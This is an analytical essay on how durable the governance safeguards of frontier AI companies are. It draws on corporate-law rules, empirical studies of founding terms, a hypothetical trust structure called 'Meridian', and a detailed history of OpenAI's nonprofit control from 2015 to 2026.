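The statute also bars some restructurings. A charitable nonprofit cannot convert into another kind of entity if doing so would end or impair its charitable status. Under the Delaware Code, a nonprofit corporation may not merge with a PBC at all. A nonprofit that wants to run its business as a PBC must continue to exist and transfer assets to the new company, and an attorney general can then examine whether the charity receives enough in return. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had this power when they negotiated with OpenAI in 2025.

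Attorneys general have wide discretion over whether to act, and most outsiders have no right to sue in their place. Attorneys general can also judge more easily whether a charity received a fair price than whether its directors are supervising an AI company well. A sale produces documents and valuations, but a board that has stopped asking its chief executive difficult questions may leave no evidence that it broke a rule.

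### A worked example

Meridian is a hypothetical AI company, a Delaware PBC whose charter fixes the board at seven. The founders own about 2.4% of the equity in ten-vote shares, which gives them 20% of the votes. A cloud company has 40% of the votes, a venture fund has 25% and a pension fund has 15%. The founders and these three investors elect three directors by majority vote, including the chief executive, who is also a founder. A trust holds a single share that elects the other four directors and has no other votes.

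The charter also has an override that ends the trust's powers if holders of at least 75% of the founder and investor votes sign a demand. Delaware law allows this because it lets the rights of a share class depend on outside events, including other people's decisions. The powers end under their own terms, without a charter amendment, so the trust should have no class vote. (Anthropic's 2023 description of its own trust included an override by a large majority of stockholders.) Apart from the override, Meridian follows the statutory defaults.

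| Change | Who must agree | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chief executive | Four of the seven directors | Any four directors |
| Abolish the trust by amending the charter | The board, holders of more than half the votes, and the trust | The trust alone, any four directors, or holders of half the votes |
| Abolish the trust through the override | Holders of 75% of the votes | The cloud company alone, or any two of the other three holders |
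| Drop PBC status | The board and holders of more than half the votes | Any four directors, or holders of half the votes |
| Merge with another company | The board and holders of more than half the votes | Any four directors, or holders of half the votes |

The trust's greatest power is over the chief executive. Its four directors can dismiss him without any votes from the founders or investors, and if they hesitate, the trustees can replace those directors by written consent. After his dismissal, he would remain a director until a majority of the founder and investor votes removed him.

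The trust is least secure against a merger. If one of its directors, through disloyalty or error, sides with the three elected by the other shareholders, the board can propose a merger that deletes the trust's share class. The cloud company and the pension fund can then approve it with their combined 55% of the votes, whereas achieving the same result through the override would take 75%. If the trustees noticed in time, they could replace that director before the merger took effect, and the new board could withdraw if the merger agreement allowed it. Giving the trust a class vote on any merger that affected its rights would remove this weakness.

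Raising the override from 75% to 85% would give the founders and the venture fund a veto each, which the cloud company already has. At 75%, the holders can end the trust if all four agree, or if all but the pension fund (85% of the votes), all but the founders (80%) or all but the venture fund (75%) agree. At 85%, they could end it only if all four agree or all but the pension fund agree. The three investors, with 80% of the votes, could no longer end the trust without the founders.

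If the trustees are doing their work well, this is an improvement, because investors who think caution costs them too much money cannot remove them. But the 85% threshold protects the trust equally well if the trustees have spent years choosing friends of the chief executive as their successors. If the investors then want a more independent body, the founders can now refuse, and the trust continues to elect a board that leaves the chief executive alone.

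The higher threshold would also be difficult to reverse. Meridian can raise it with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes, without a class vote by the trust, because the change makes the trust safer. Lowering it again would weaken the trust's rights, so the trust would probably have to consent.

Meridian's lawyers could reduce the problem by setting different thresholds for different outcomes, such as 85% to abolish the trust but 70% to replace it with another body that has the same powers and no financial stake. The three investors could then replace a passive trust over the founders' objection. However, they could also replace an active one, and someone would have to judge whether the new body was independent of the investors.

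## How long founding terms last in ordinary companies

The law determines who can change a founding term. Researchers have measured how often these terms change by following thousands of ordinary companies, from start-ups with ten employees to large listed corporations. No company in these samples grew as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the reasons a term lasted matter as much as how long it lasted.

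### Founders' plans and founders' jobs

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied technology firms in Silicon Valley that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. Its researchers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model he or she had started with, and asked the current chief executive what model the firm had now. They coded the answers by what would attach employees to the firm, how it would select them and how it would coordinate their work. A founder with a "commitment" model, for example, wanted employees to feel that they belonged, hired for cultural fit and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line.

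Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founder's and the chief executive's answers at 156 firms. In 60% of the firms, the two had the same type of model. This figure overstates how many firms kept the founder's model, because the researchers put every unusual combination into one category, so a change from one unusual combination to another did not count. About half of the firms had changed at least one element of the model.

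Firms that had changed their model failed at about three times the rate of the others, after adjustment for industry, revenue and market conditions. Of the 154 firms that the researchers followed until June 2001, 28 failed. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on failure, but it slowed the growth in market value of firms that went public. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that changing the model hurt firms partly because employees left afterwards, and performance then suffered. Most of the extra departures seem to have been among the most senior staff.

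A firm that is already in trouble may be more likely both to change its model and to fail, so the change may not have caused all the harm. The sample also leaves out firms that failed before the researchers arrived. Founders described their original plans from memory, but they probably did not just adapt the story to fit the present, since their recollections predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's model did not. The theory of imprinting predicts this pattern.

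Noam Wasserman reported in 2008 that, in a study of 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing. He had earlier found that raising a new round of money made a founder's replacement more likely, which he called a paradox of success. Later work on other start-ups also linked replacement to funding rounds but found no link to sales growth, so investors' power may explain more of the pattern than success does.

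Removing a founder does not necessarily make a company easier to change. Murray's *Founder turnover can leave startups stranded* describes research by Kim and Kim (2024), who found that departing founders can take with them capabilities the company needs to change direction.

### Who controls a start-up's board

Ewens and Malenko (*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 venture-funded start-ups between 2002 and 2017. They combined regulatory filings with commercial data and classified many directors by hand, because commercial databases often miss executive directors. At the first funding round, founders and other executives most often had the majority, in 47% of companies. At the second, neither executives nor venture investors had a majority in 36% of companies, so independent directors held the deciding vote. By the fourth, venture investors had a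 majority in 62%.

Only companies that keep attracting investors reach a fourth round, so the 62% does not describe start-ups in general. But changes within individual companies follow the same pattern. When founders lost their majority from one year to the next, the board passed to shared control 71% of the time, and when shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time. Founders' shrinking equity share explains only part of this.

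The pattern also depends on the relative bargaining power of founders and investors. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round among companies that raised their first money in 2003, but only about 25% among those that started in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute the fall to a growing supply of capital, which strengthened founders' position. They also found that investors became less likely to control boards in industries where cloud computing had cut the cost of starting a company.

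### Takeover defences after a listing

Terms last much longer once a company is listed. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) tracked six defences at 2,283 American companies that went public between 1997 and 2011, excluding those with two classes of voting shares. The defences included staggered boards, supermajority requirements and large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. From one year to the next, a company with defences kept all of them 98.7% of the time. Over the period studied, 93.3% of companies removed none, though the data covered only about seven years for the average company.

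Companies may keep a defence because it is useful, so Johnson and colleagues also examined how investors valued defences. They used Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Each additional defence was associated with an average of $23 million more in company value at the time of listing, but $41.5 million less among companies that had been listed for ten years. The relationship turned negative after four or five years, yet most companies kept their defences.

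By 2014, other companies had bought 45% of the sample and another 26% had left the stock market for other reasons, so the survivors might have been unusual. But the same reversal appeared within a fixed group of 544 companies that lasted at least ten years, and it was strongest in those that never changed a defence. The old defences therefore didn't stay because they were useful to shareholders, although managers may well have found them useful. Companies were more likely to drop a defence if it had become expensive and their shareholders could easily act together.

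Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty Years of Change*, found that shareholders have become better at this. They used machine learning and text analysis to identify staggered boards at nearly all US listed companies from 1991 to 2020. The proportion of companies with a staggered board fell from 60% to 12% among the large companies in the S&P 500, but rose from 42% to 52% outside the broader S&P 1500. In the 1990s, older companies were only slightly less likely than young ones to have a staggered board. Between 2011 and 2020, 73% of the youngest companies had one, compared with 33% of the oldest. The reversal in value also disappeared in that decade.

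Guernsey and colleagues suggest that index funds helped, since a fund that cannot sell a company's shares has to press for changes instead. Hedge funds and shareholder proposals added pressure, and a Harvard Law School campaign called the Shareholder Rights Project targeted many S&P 500 companies. The researchers cannot prove that any of this caused the decline. Still, a clause that was close to permanent in the 1990s became removable twenty years later, mostly because shareholders were more willing and able to use votes they already had.

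Most newly listed companies still keep their staggered boards. Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025) reported on a survey by the law firm Cooley of 225 companies. About 88% had a staggered board immediately after listing, and 80% of those that remained listed kept it.

### Charters that nobody can amend

A charter amendment at Phillips 66, an American oil refiner, failed even though the board supported it and it won more than 98% of the votes cast. The charter required the approval of 80% of all outstanding shares, so even with 98% support, holders of about 82% of the shares had to vote. Holders of 16% of the shares had not told their brokers how to vote. Brokers could once vote such shares themselves, and usually sided with management, but in 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped allowing this for charter amendments.

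Hirst, in *Frozen Charters*, found 63 amendments that failed in the next three years despite the support of at least 90% of the votes cast. He calculated that 54 of them would have passed under the old rule, if shareholders had otherwise behaved the same way. He also estimated that between 13% and 15% of US corporations could no longer amend part of their charter. (Hirst had been associate director of the Shareholder Rights Project, whose clients had pressed for the amendments at Phillips 66 and many of the other companies.)

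These clauses stayed in force without anyone having to defend them, because shareholders paid no attention and an exchange rule that the companies had not chosen made the clauses harder to remove. A requirement that counts all outstanding shares becomes harder to meet as a company gains small shareholders who don't vote. Some owners make charters hard to amend deliberately. Private equity firms that list a company often include a supermajority requirement that takes effect only after their own voting power falls below a set level, so the charter becomes hard to amend just as the other shareholders gain enough votes to try.

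### Supervoting shares and their sunsets

Special voting classes are even harder to remove, because the person who benefits from them usually has the deciding votes. Minerva Analytics' *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights* (2025) reported that more than 40% of US technology companies go public with more than one voting class, and that shareholder proposals to end these structures have consistently failed. That the proposals keep failing despite investors' discontent is good evidence that the structures are locked in.

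Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that no company should keep a dual-class structure forever. A founder's special skill may justify extra votes at first, but it can fade as the founder ages or the market changes. Meanwhile, the founder can sell most of their shares and remain in control, which makes the founder more likely to block a worthwhile reform. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose ending the structure after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend it.

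In a 2019 comment on the website of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Bernard Sharfman pointed to his own case against mandatory time limits. He argues that because a few companies produce most of the stock market's gains, a rule that disrupted one of them could cost investors more than it saved them elsewhere. Frontier AI companies could be among those few, but his argument is about investors' returns and doesn't address whether a founder might misuse the company's AI.

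*Dual Class* (2025) cites Minerva's finding that almost four-fifths of 259 US companies with unequal voting shares had at least one sunset, though usually not on the terms investors prefer. Under its own voting policy, Minerva looks for a time limit of at most seven years. A sunset that depends on the founder's death or departure may not take effect for decades.

A company can also extend a sunset before it arrives. *Extending dual-class stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2024) explains that Delaware judges have applied a demanding test to extensions, requiring those who benefit to show that the deal was entirely fair. The Court of Chancery still accepted an extension at the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, which had obtained approval from independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes.

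Some controllers give up their extra votes even when no sunset clause requires it. More than a hundred European companies voluntarily merged their share classes between 1996 and 2009, and the economists Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that the companies' market value tended to rise afterwards. Pajuste's earlier work suggests that controllers agree more readily when they have little voting power to lose and the company wants to raise money. These cases therefore give little reason to expect that a founder whose control depends entirely on the extra votes would give them up.

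### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, and some have done so for generations. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876. Its charter long required it to own a majority of the brewing company's shares. In 2007, the foundation reduced the requirement to a quarter of the shares so that Carlsberg could raise money for a large acquisition, but it kept its majority of the votes.

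The Novo Nordisk Foundation has controlled the drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades, but the company's board changed within weeks in late 2025. The foundation holds slightly more than a quarter of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes. After a disagreement with the foundation about how fast to renew the board, the company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as the company's chair.

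In a 2018 study, Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish foundations were unusually stable owners, and that the companies they owned changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Selection could explain part of this, since founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Danish law also contributes, because a foundation generally needs a public authority's permission to amend its charter. Foundations may not last as well in countries without such supervision.

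Like the OpenAI Foundation, and unlike the trustees of Anthropic's trust, these foundations profit when the company does.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examine the result in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, as reported by Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. For two decades, disagreements stayed private. In 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Seven US states then sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth nearly $1 billion.

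In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had tried to prevent this. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. In December 2025, under its new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the chair of the independent board and two other directors ineligible to continue.

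Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. The second conclusion is easier to accept. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the boycott announcement, but Unilever also made an unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in that period, so the boycott cannot account for the whole loss. The directors' powers formally lasted more than twenty years, but when the directors used them on something that mattered to Unilever, the company found a way around them.

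According to Fried and Reiter, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had guardians of this kind. They presumably exclude the Danish foundations because those are controlling shareholders themselves. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but Ben & Jerry's shows how a parent that controls the assets can defeat a guardian that controls only certain decisions.

### What carries over to frontier AI companies

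In these studies, charter clauses, special voting classes and foundation ownership tend to last, while board composition and founder control in venture-funded companies do not. The difference depends mostly on whose consent a change requires. New investors can demand board seats as a condition of investing, so control of the board can change with every funding round. A voting class normally continues until its holder agrees to give it up or a sunset takes effect.

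Averages from ordinary start-ups are a poor guide to a company that reaches a value of around a trillion dollars about a decade after its founding. Such a company needs far more capital, which should strengthen investors, but many investors compete to provide it, which strengthens the founders. Ewens and Malenko's finding about bargaining power should still apply, though their percentages probably do not.

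The decline of staggered boards in the S&P 500 also applies only partly to frontier AI companies. A company large enough for the S&P 500 attracts index funds and activists soon after it lists, so clauses that ordinary shareholders can vote down may disappear sooner than at a smaller company. But at Meta and SpaceX, the other shareholders cannot outvote the founder.

The Stanford results on employees may carry over better to frontier AI companies, which, like Silicon Valley firms in the late 1990s, depend on scarce specialists who can easily find other jobs. If a change in how such a company treats its staff drives out senior researchers, the damage could be much greater than in the original sample. This risk gives those researchers some influence that isn't written into any charter.

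Rapid growth also makes a term's age a poor measure of how firmly it is fixed. In ten years, a frontier AI company may bring in more investors with the power to insist on a clause's removal than a slow-growing manufacturer does in forty. The number of funding rounds a clause has survived is probably a better guide.

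## Nonprofit control at OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit has kept legal control of the company through every funding round since 2019, but that control covers much less than it once did. In 2015 the nonprofit was the whole organisation. By late 2026 it was the parent of a company that investors valued at more than a trillion dollars. It could still choose that company's directors and veto its decisions on safety, but it no longer ran the business and had given up its claim on the largest profits.

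### The 2015 charity and the 2017 dispute

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Under its first charter, the corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Nobody owned shares, so nobody could demand a return or sell control. The directors could amend the charter on their own, and they later rewrote its purpose. The current purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

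The founders also considered an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. In a November 2015 email to Altman, Musk wrote that this structure would probably be better.

The founders returned to the question in 2017, when they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than donors were likely to give. They discussed creating a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, warning that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want such control and that his initial control of the company would diminish quickly. Sutskever answered that it was still a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become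 a dictator if he chose to, since they could build one without that possibility. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He later suggested attaching it to Tesla, his car company, and left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

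Musk and OpenAI later fought in court, and each side released the emails that helped its case. The emails are still good evidence of what worried the founders, who wrote them years before any lawsuit. Insider misuse was already the central issue in their argument about structure when OpenAI had no product to sell.

September 2017 fits Capoccia and Kelemen's test for a critical juncture at least as well as the founding does. People with bargaining power disagreed about several real options, and no rule in the charter settled the dispute. Musk could withhold money, and Sutskever and Brockman could leave and take researchers with them, but none of them could impose a structure on the others. The nonprofit survived because its founders could not agree on who should control its replacement.

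### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI still needed money, so in March 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit. The board did not need anyone else's approval to do this, and the nonprofit would manage the subsidiary itself.

The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set a lower limit for investors in later rounds. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

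In its subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI also advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try, and that its duty to the mission came first.

These terms gave the nonprofit a clear legal right to act against its investors' financial interests. But investors could still decline to put in more money, and OpenAI needed more every year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and, according to Fortune (2026), $13.8 billion in all. OpenAI began to loosen the cap on investors' returns well before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years and multiply it by about six in ten.

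The 2019 change was an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call layering. The board left the charity in place and added a new group of claimants alongside it. Over the next five years, this group became the main source of pressure on the charity's control.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, about a year after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a PBC that ran and controlled the business. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, would then have had almost no say over the company.

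OpenAI argued mainly that it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It also said that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and that it left the nonprofit with little to do except control a company. OpenAI said that a large block of valuable shares could make the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in history. Altman added in May 2025 that a profit cap had made sense when it seemed that one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

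Altman's point about competition is partly right. The cap matters only if a company makes enormous profits, and competition makes that less likely. But if such profits are unlikely, the cap would also cost investors very little, and it is hard to see why they would insist on removing it. They may have disliked an unfamiliar contract, or they may have thought enormous profits were possible and wanted them.

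Investors insisted that OpenAI restructure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI had not converted within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, disclosed in 2025 that a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI created part of the urgency itself by accepting these deadlines before any regulator had agreed to the plan.

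Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Former employees and outside experts published an open letter against the plan in April 2025. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI also credited its discussions with them in its announcement. Both sides had an interest in giving this explanation, but it fits the timing and neither has offered another.

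Defence against a takeover may have been a further reason. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times article reporting that OpenAI was by then considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to prevent a hostile takeover. A nonprofit that appoints every director protects the mission if its own directors put the mission first, but it protects the company's management from shareholders if they are mainly loyal to management.

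Investors turned out not to need an end to nonprofit control. SoftBank completed its investment under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, which kept nonprofit control and abolished the cap on investors' returns. The right to choose directors cost investors less than the founding terms that limited their returns, which helps explain why it outlasted them.

### The terms of October 2025

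OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had to approve it, and either attorney general could have gone to court to stop it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in this case are all of humanity. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for the review. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier structure and with the abandoned plan:

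| Term | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit company | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security decisions |
| Authority over AGI once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
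| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, as reported in 2023, and all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, from press reports | 26% and a warrant for more shares |

The Foundation's powers over directors come with a special class of shares, Class N. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them, for as long as it holds these shares. It must also approve in writing any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of the business, and most new shares that would carry a vote on directors. The same requirement applies to any change to the charter or bylaws that would specifically harm the holder of Class N, "including by way of merger or otherwise". This wording blocks the route by which Meridian's investors could have abolished its trust.

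Other shareholders have one way to influence the board. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's shares make this difficult. If it votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they cannot reach without Microsoft's 27%. Issuing new shares weakens this protection by diluting the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 15%, about 78% of the remaining votes would be enough. The shareholders still could not choose the replacement, but a director who expected removal might become more attentive to them.

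On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore has firm legal ground to vote to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but not to vote to release it because investors want the revenue. The duty's weak point is its scope. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security decision, and Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. Decisions about which employees may use an unreleased model without its safeguards ought to count, and they may be the most important decisions for insider misuse.

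The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and it has delayed releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee its approval right. A September 2024 resolution sets the scope of its authority, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may veto.

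This is a decision right rather than a policy because the company's management cannot cancel it. The Foundation's board can change it, but must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change.

The Foundation must also give the attorney general of California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction of the Class N rights. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter. If he wants experts to examine one of these transactions, the Foundation pays for them. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

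The attorney general's right to notice is weaker than a veto, because once the 21 days are over, the Foundation can go ahead unless the attorney general persuades it to stop or gets a court to stop it. Several of the main protections also last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares.

California also sought economic benefits for itself. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. These economic interests give Attorney General Bonta reasons to be careful with the company he supervises, although he sued it a year later.

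### What the charity gave up and what it received

The 74% in Fortune's statement that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" is the share of the equity that others own. The power to choose directors stayed with Class N. It is harder to say whether the Foundation got a fair price for the profits above the cap.

Whether the nonprofit receives more under the old or new terms depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out to its owners. Let *V* be that total, and *C* the total payout at which every investor would have reached their cap. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received about 2% of the payouts up to *C* and all of the rest, or 0.02*C* + (*V* − *C*). With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26*V*. By this rough calculation, the two are equal when *V* is about 1.32 times *C*. The new terms are better for the nonprofit unless total payouts exceed that amount.

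If *C* were $3 trillion, for example, the new terms would be better for the Foundation up to a total payout of about $4 trillion. At $10 trillion, the Foundation would receive $2.6 trillion instead of about $7.1 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate *C*, and this sketch ignores later share issues. It still shows that the charity gained in ordinary outcomes but lost in the extreme ones for which the founders of the capped-profit company had designed the cap.

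The warrant restores part of this by giving the Foundation additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will encourage the Foundation, and so the Safety and Security Committee, to favour speed. The effect is probably modest, since share price growth of about 17% a year would reach the target.

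The earlier structure also excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to commercialise AGI. Not For Private Gain calls the end of this arrangement "a poignant loss". The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, still promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general required the company to adopt these principles, but the promise isn't in its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company.

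Critics also complain that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Fortune found that OpenAI changed the mission's wording six times in nine annual tax filings, and that the last change dropped every mention of safety. These changes matter less than they seem to because a tax filing does not set the mission. The purpose in the Foundation's charter stayed the same through the recapitalisation, and Jennings's office interprets it as including safe development.

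OpenAI had predicted that the charity would be richly funded. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In March of that year, the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5% of the stake's September value.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. According to *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026), he argued that OpenAI betrayed its mission to the public by becoming a for-profit business. His main legal claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use them only for the purpose he gave them for. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided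 he controlled it, and that he was now suing a competitor of xAI.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The verdict in May was that Musk had brought his claims too late.

No court has decided whether the early donations created a trust, whether the 2019 subsidiary or the 2025 recapitalisation broke its terms, or what a judge should do about a breach after outsiders have invested billions. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, she called the strength of the trust claim a toss-up. A successful appeal on timing would ordinarily lead to more proceedings on these questions, not to a ruling in Musk's favour.

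The outcome also shows how hard it is for a private party to challenge gradual change. The time limit usually starts when the claimant knew or should have known of the breach. A donor who sues over a small departure from the founding terms has little harm to show, but one who waits to see whether it becomes a large one may lose the right to sue over either. Attorneys general are in a better position, since California's has ten years under state law to sue over charitable assets. The 2025 memorandum states that it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation, so the agreement with California did not affect Musk's case.

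The trial produced evidence about how the new structure works. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

### The position in December 2026

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano, a safety researcher, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

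*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the first anniversary of the agreement, calls this the bare minimum. It was the minimum in number, but Christiano knows the subject the committee supervises, and Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a director with such expertise.

The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. This overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove company directors harder to use. Suppose the two nonprofit-only directors wanted to replace a company board that was protecting a chief executive who misused the company's AI. They would need six votes, so at least four members of the company's board would have to vote to replace it. The memorandum provides for annual training to address these divided loyalties.

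The company's board also decides which of its own directors are independent. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk trial about a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

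In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company is therefore not necessarily to blame for the lack of oversight staff, since the Foundation may not have asked for them.

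The memorandum also requires OpenAI to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published a report by early September. If the year is counted from the recapitalisation, the first was due around 28 October 2026, and it is not clear whether OpenAI met that date. The report is the only regular account the public is entitled to. The meetings with the attorneys general, the contract and the resolution that define the committee's powers are all private.

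OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the Class N powers, which depend on the Foundation keeping its Class N shares, not on who owns the other shares. But companies often reorganise their share classes before listing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive.

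If they do, OpenAI will probably qualify as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, as Anthropic does. Those rules would then allow it to operate without a majority of independent directors, but the memorandum still requires one, along with fully independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

### Whether the founding form failed

This history can be read as a failure of the nonprofit form. Investors wanted the economic terms removed and succeeded. The profit cap, the reservation of AGI and the mission's priority in decisions not about safety are all gone. The remaining restraint depends on a board whose members mostly also sit on the board it supervises.

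This reading wrongly treats the cap as part of the founding design. OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019 as a compromise with its original rule against private gain. If the test is whether OpenAI kept its founding economics, OpenAI failed it within four years. The cap looks like an improvisation, and it held for six years under heavy pressure, which is a respectable record for a term that every new investor had a reason to oppose.

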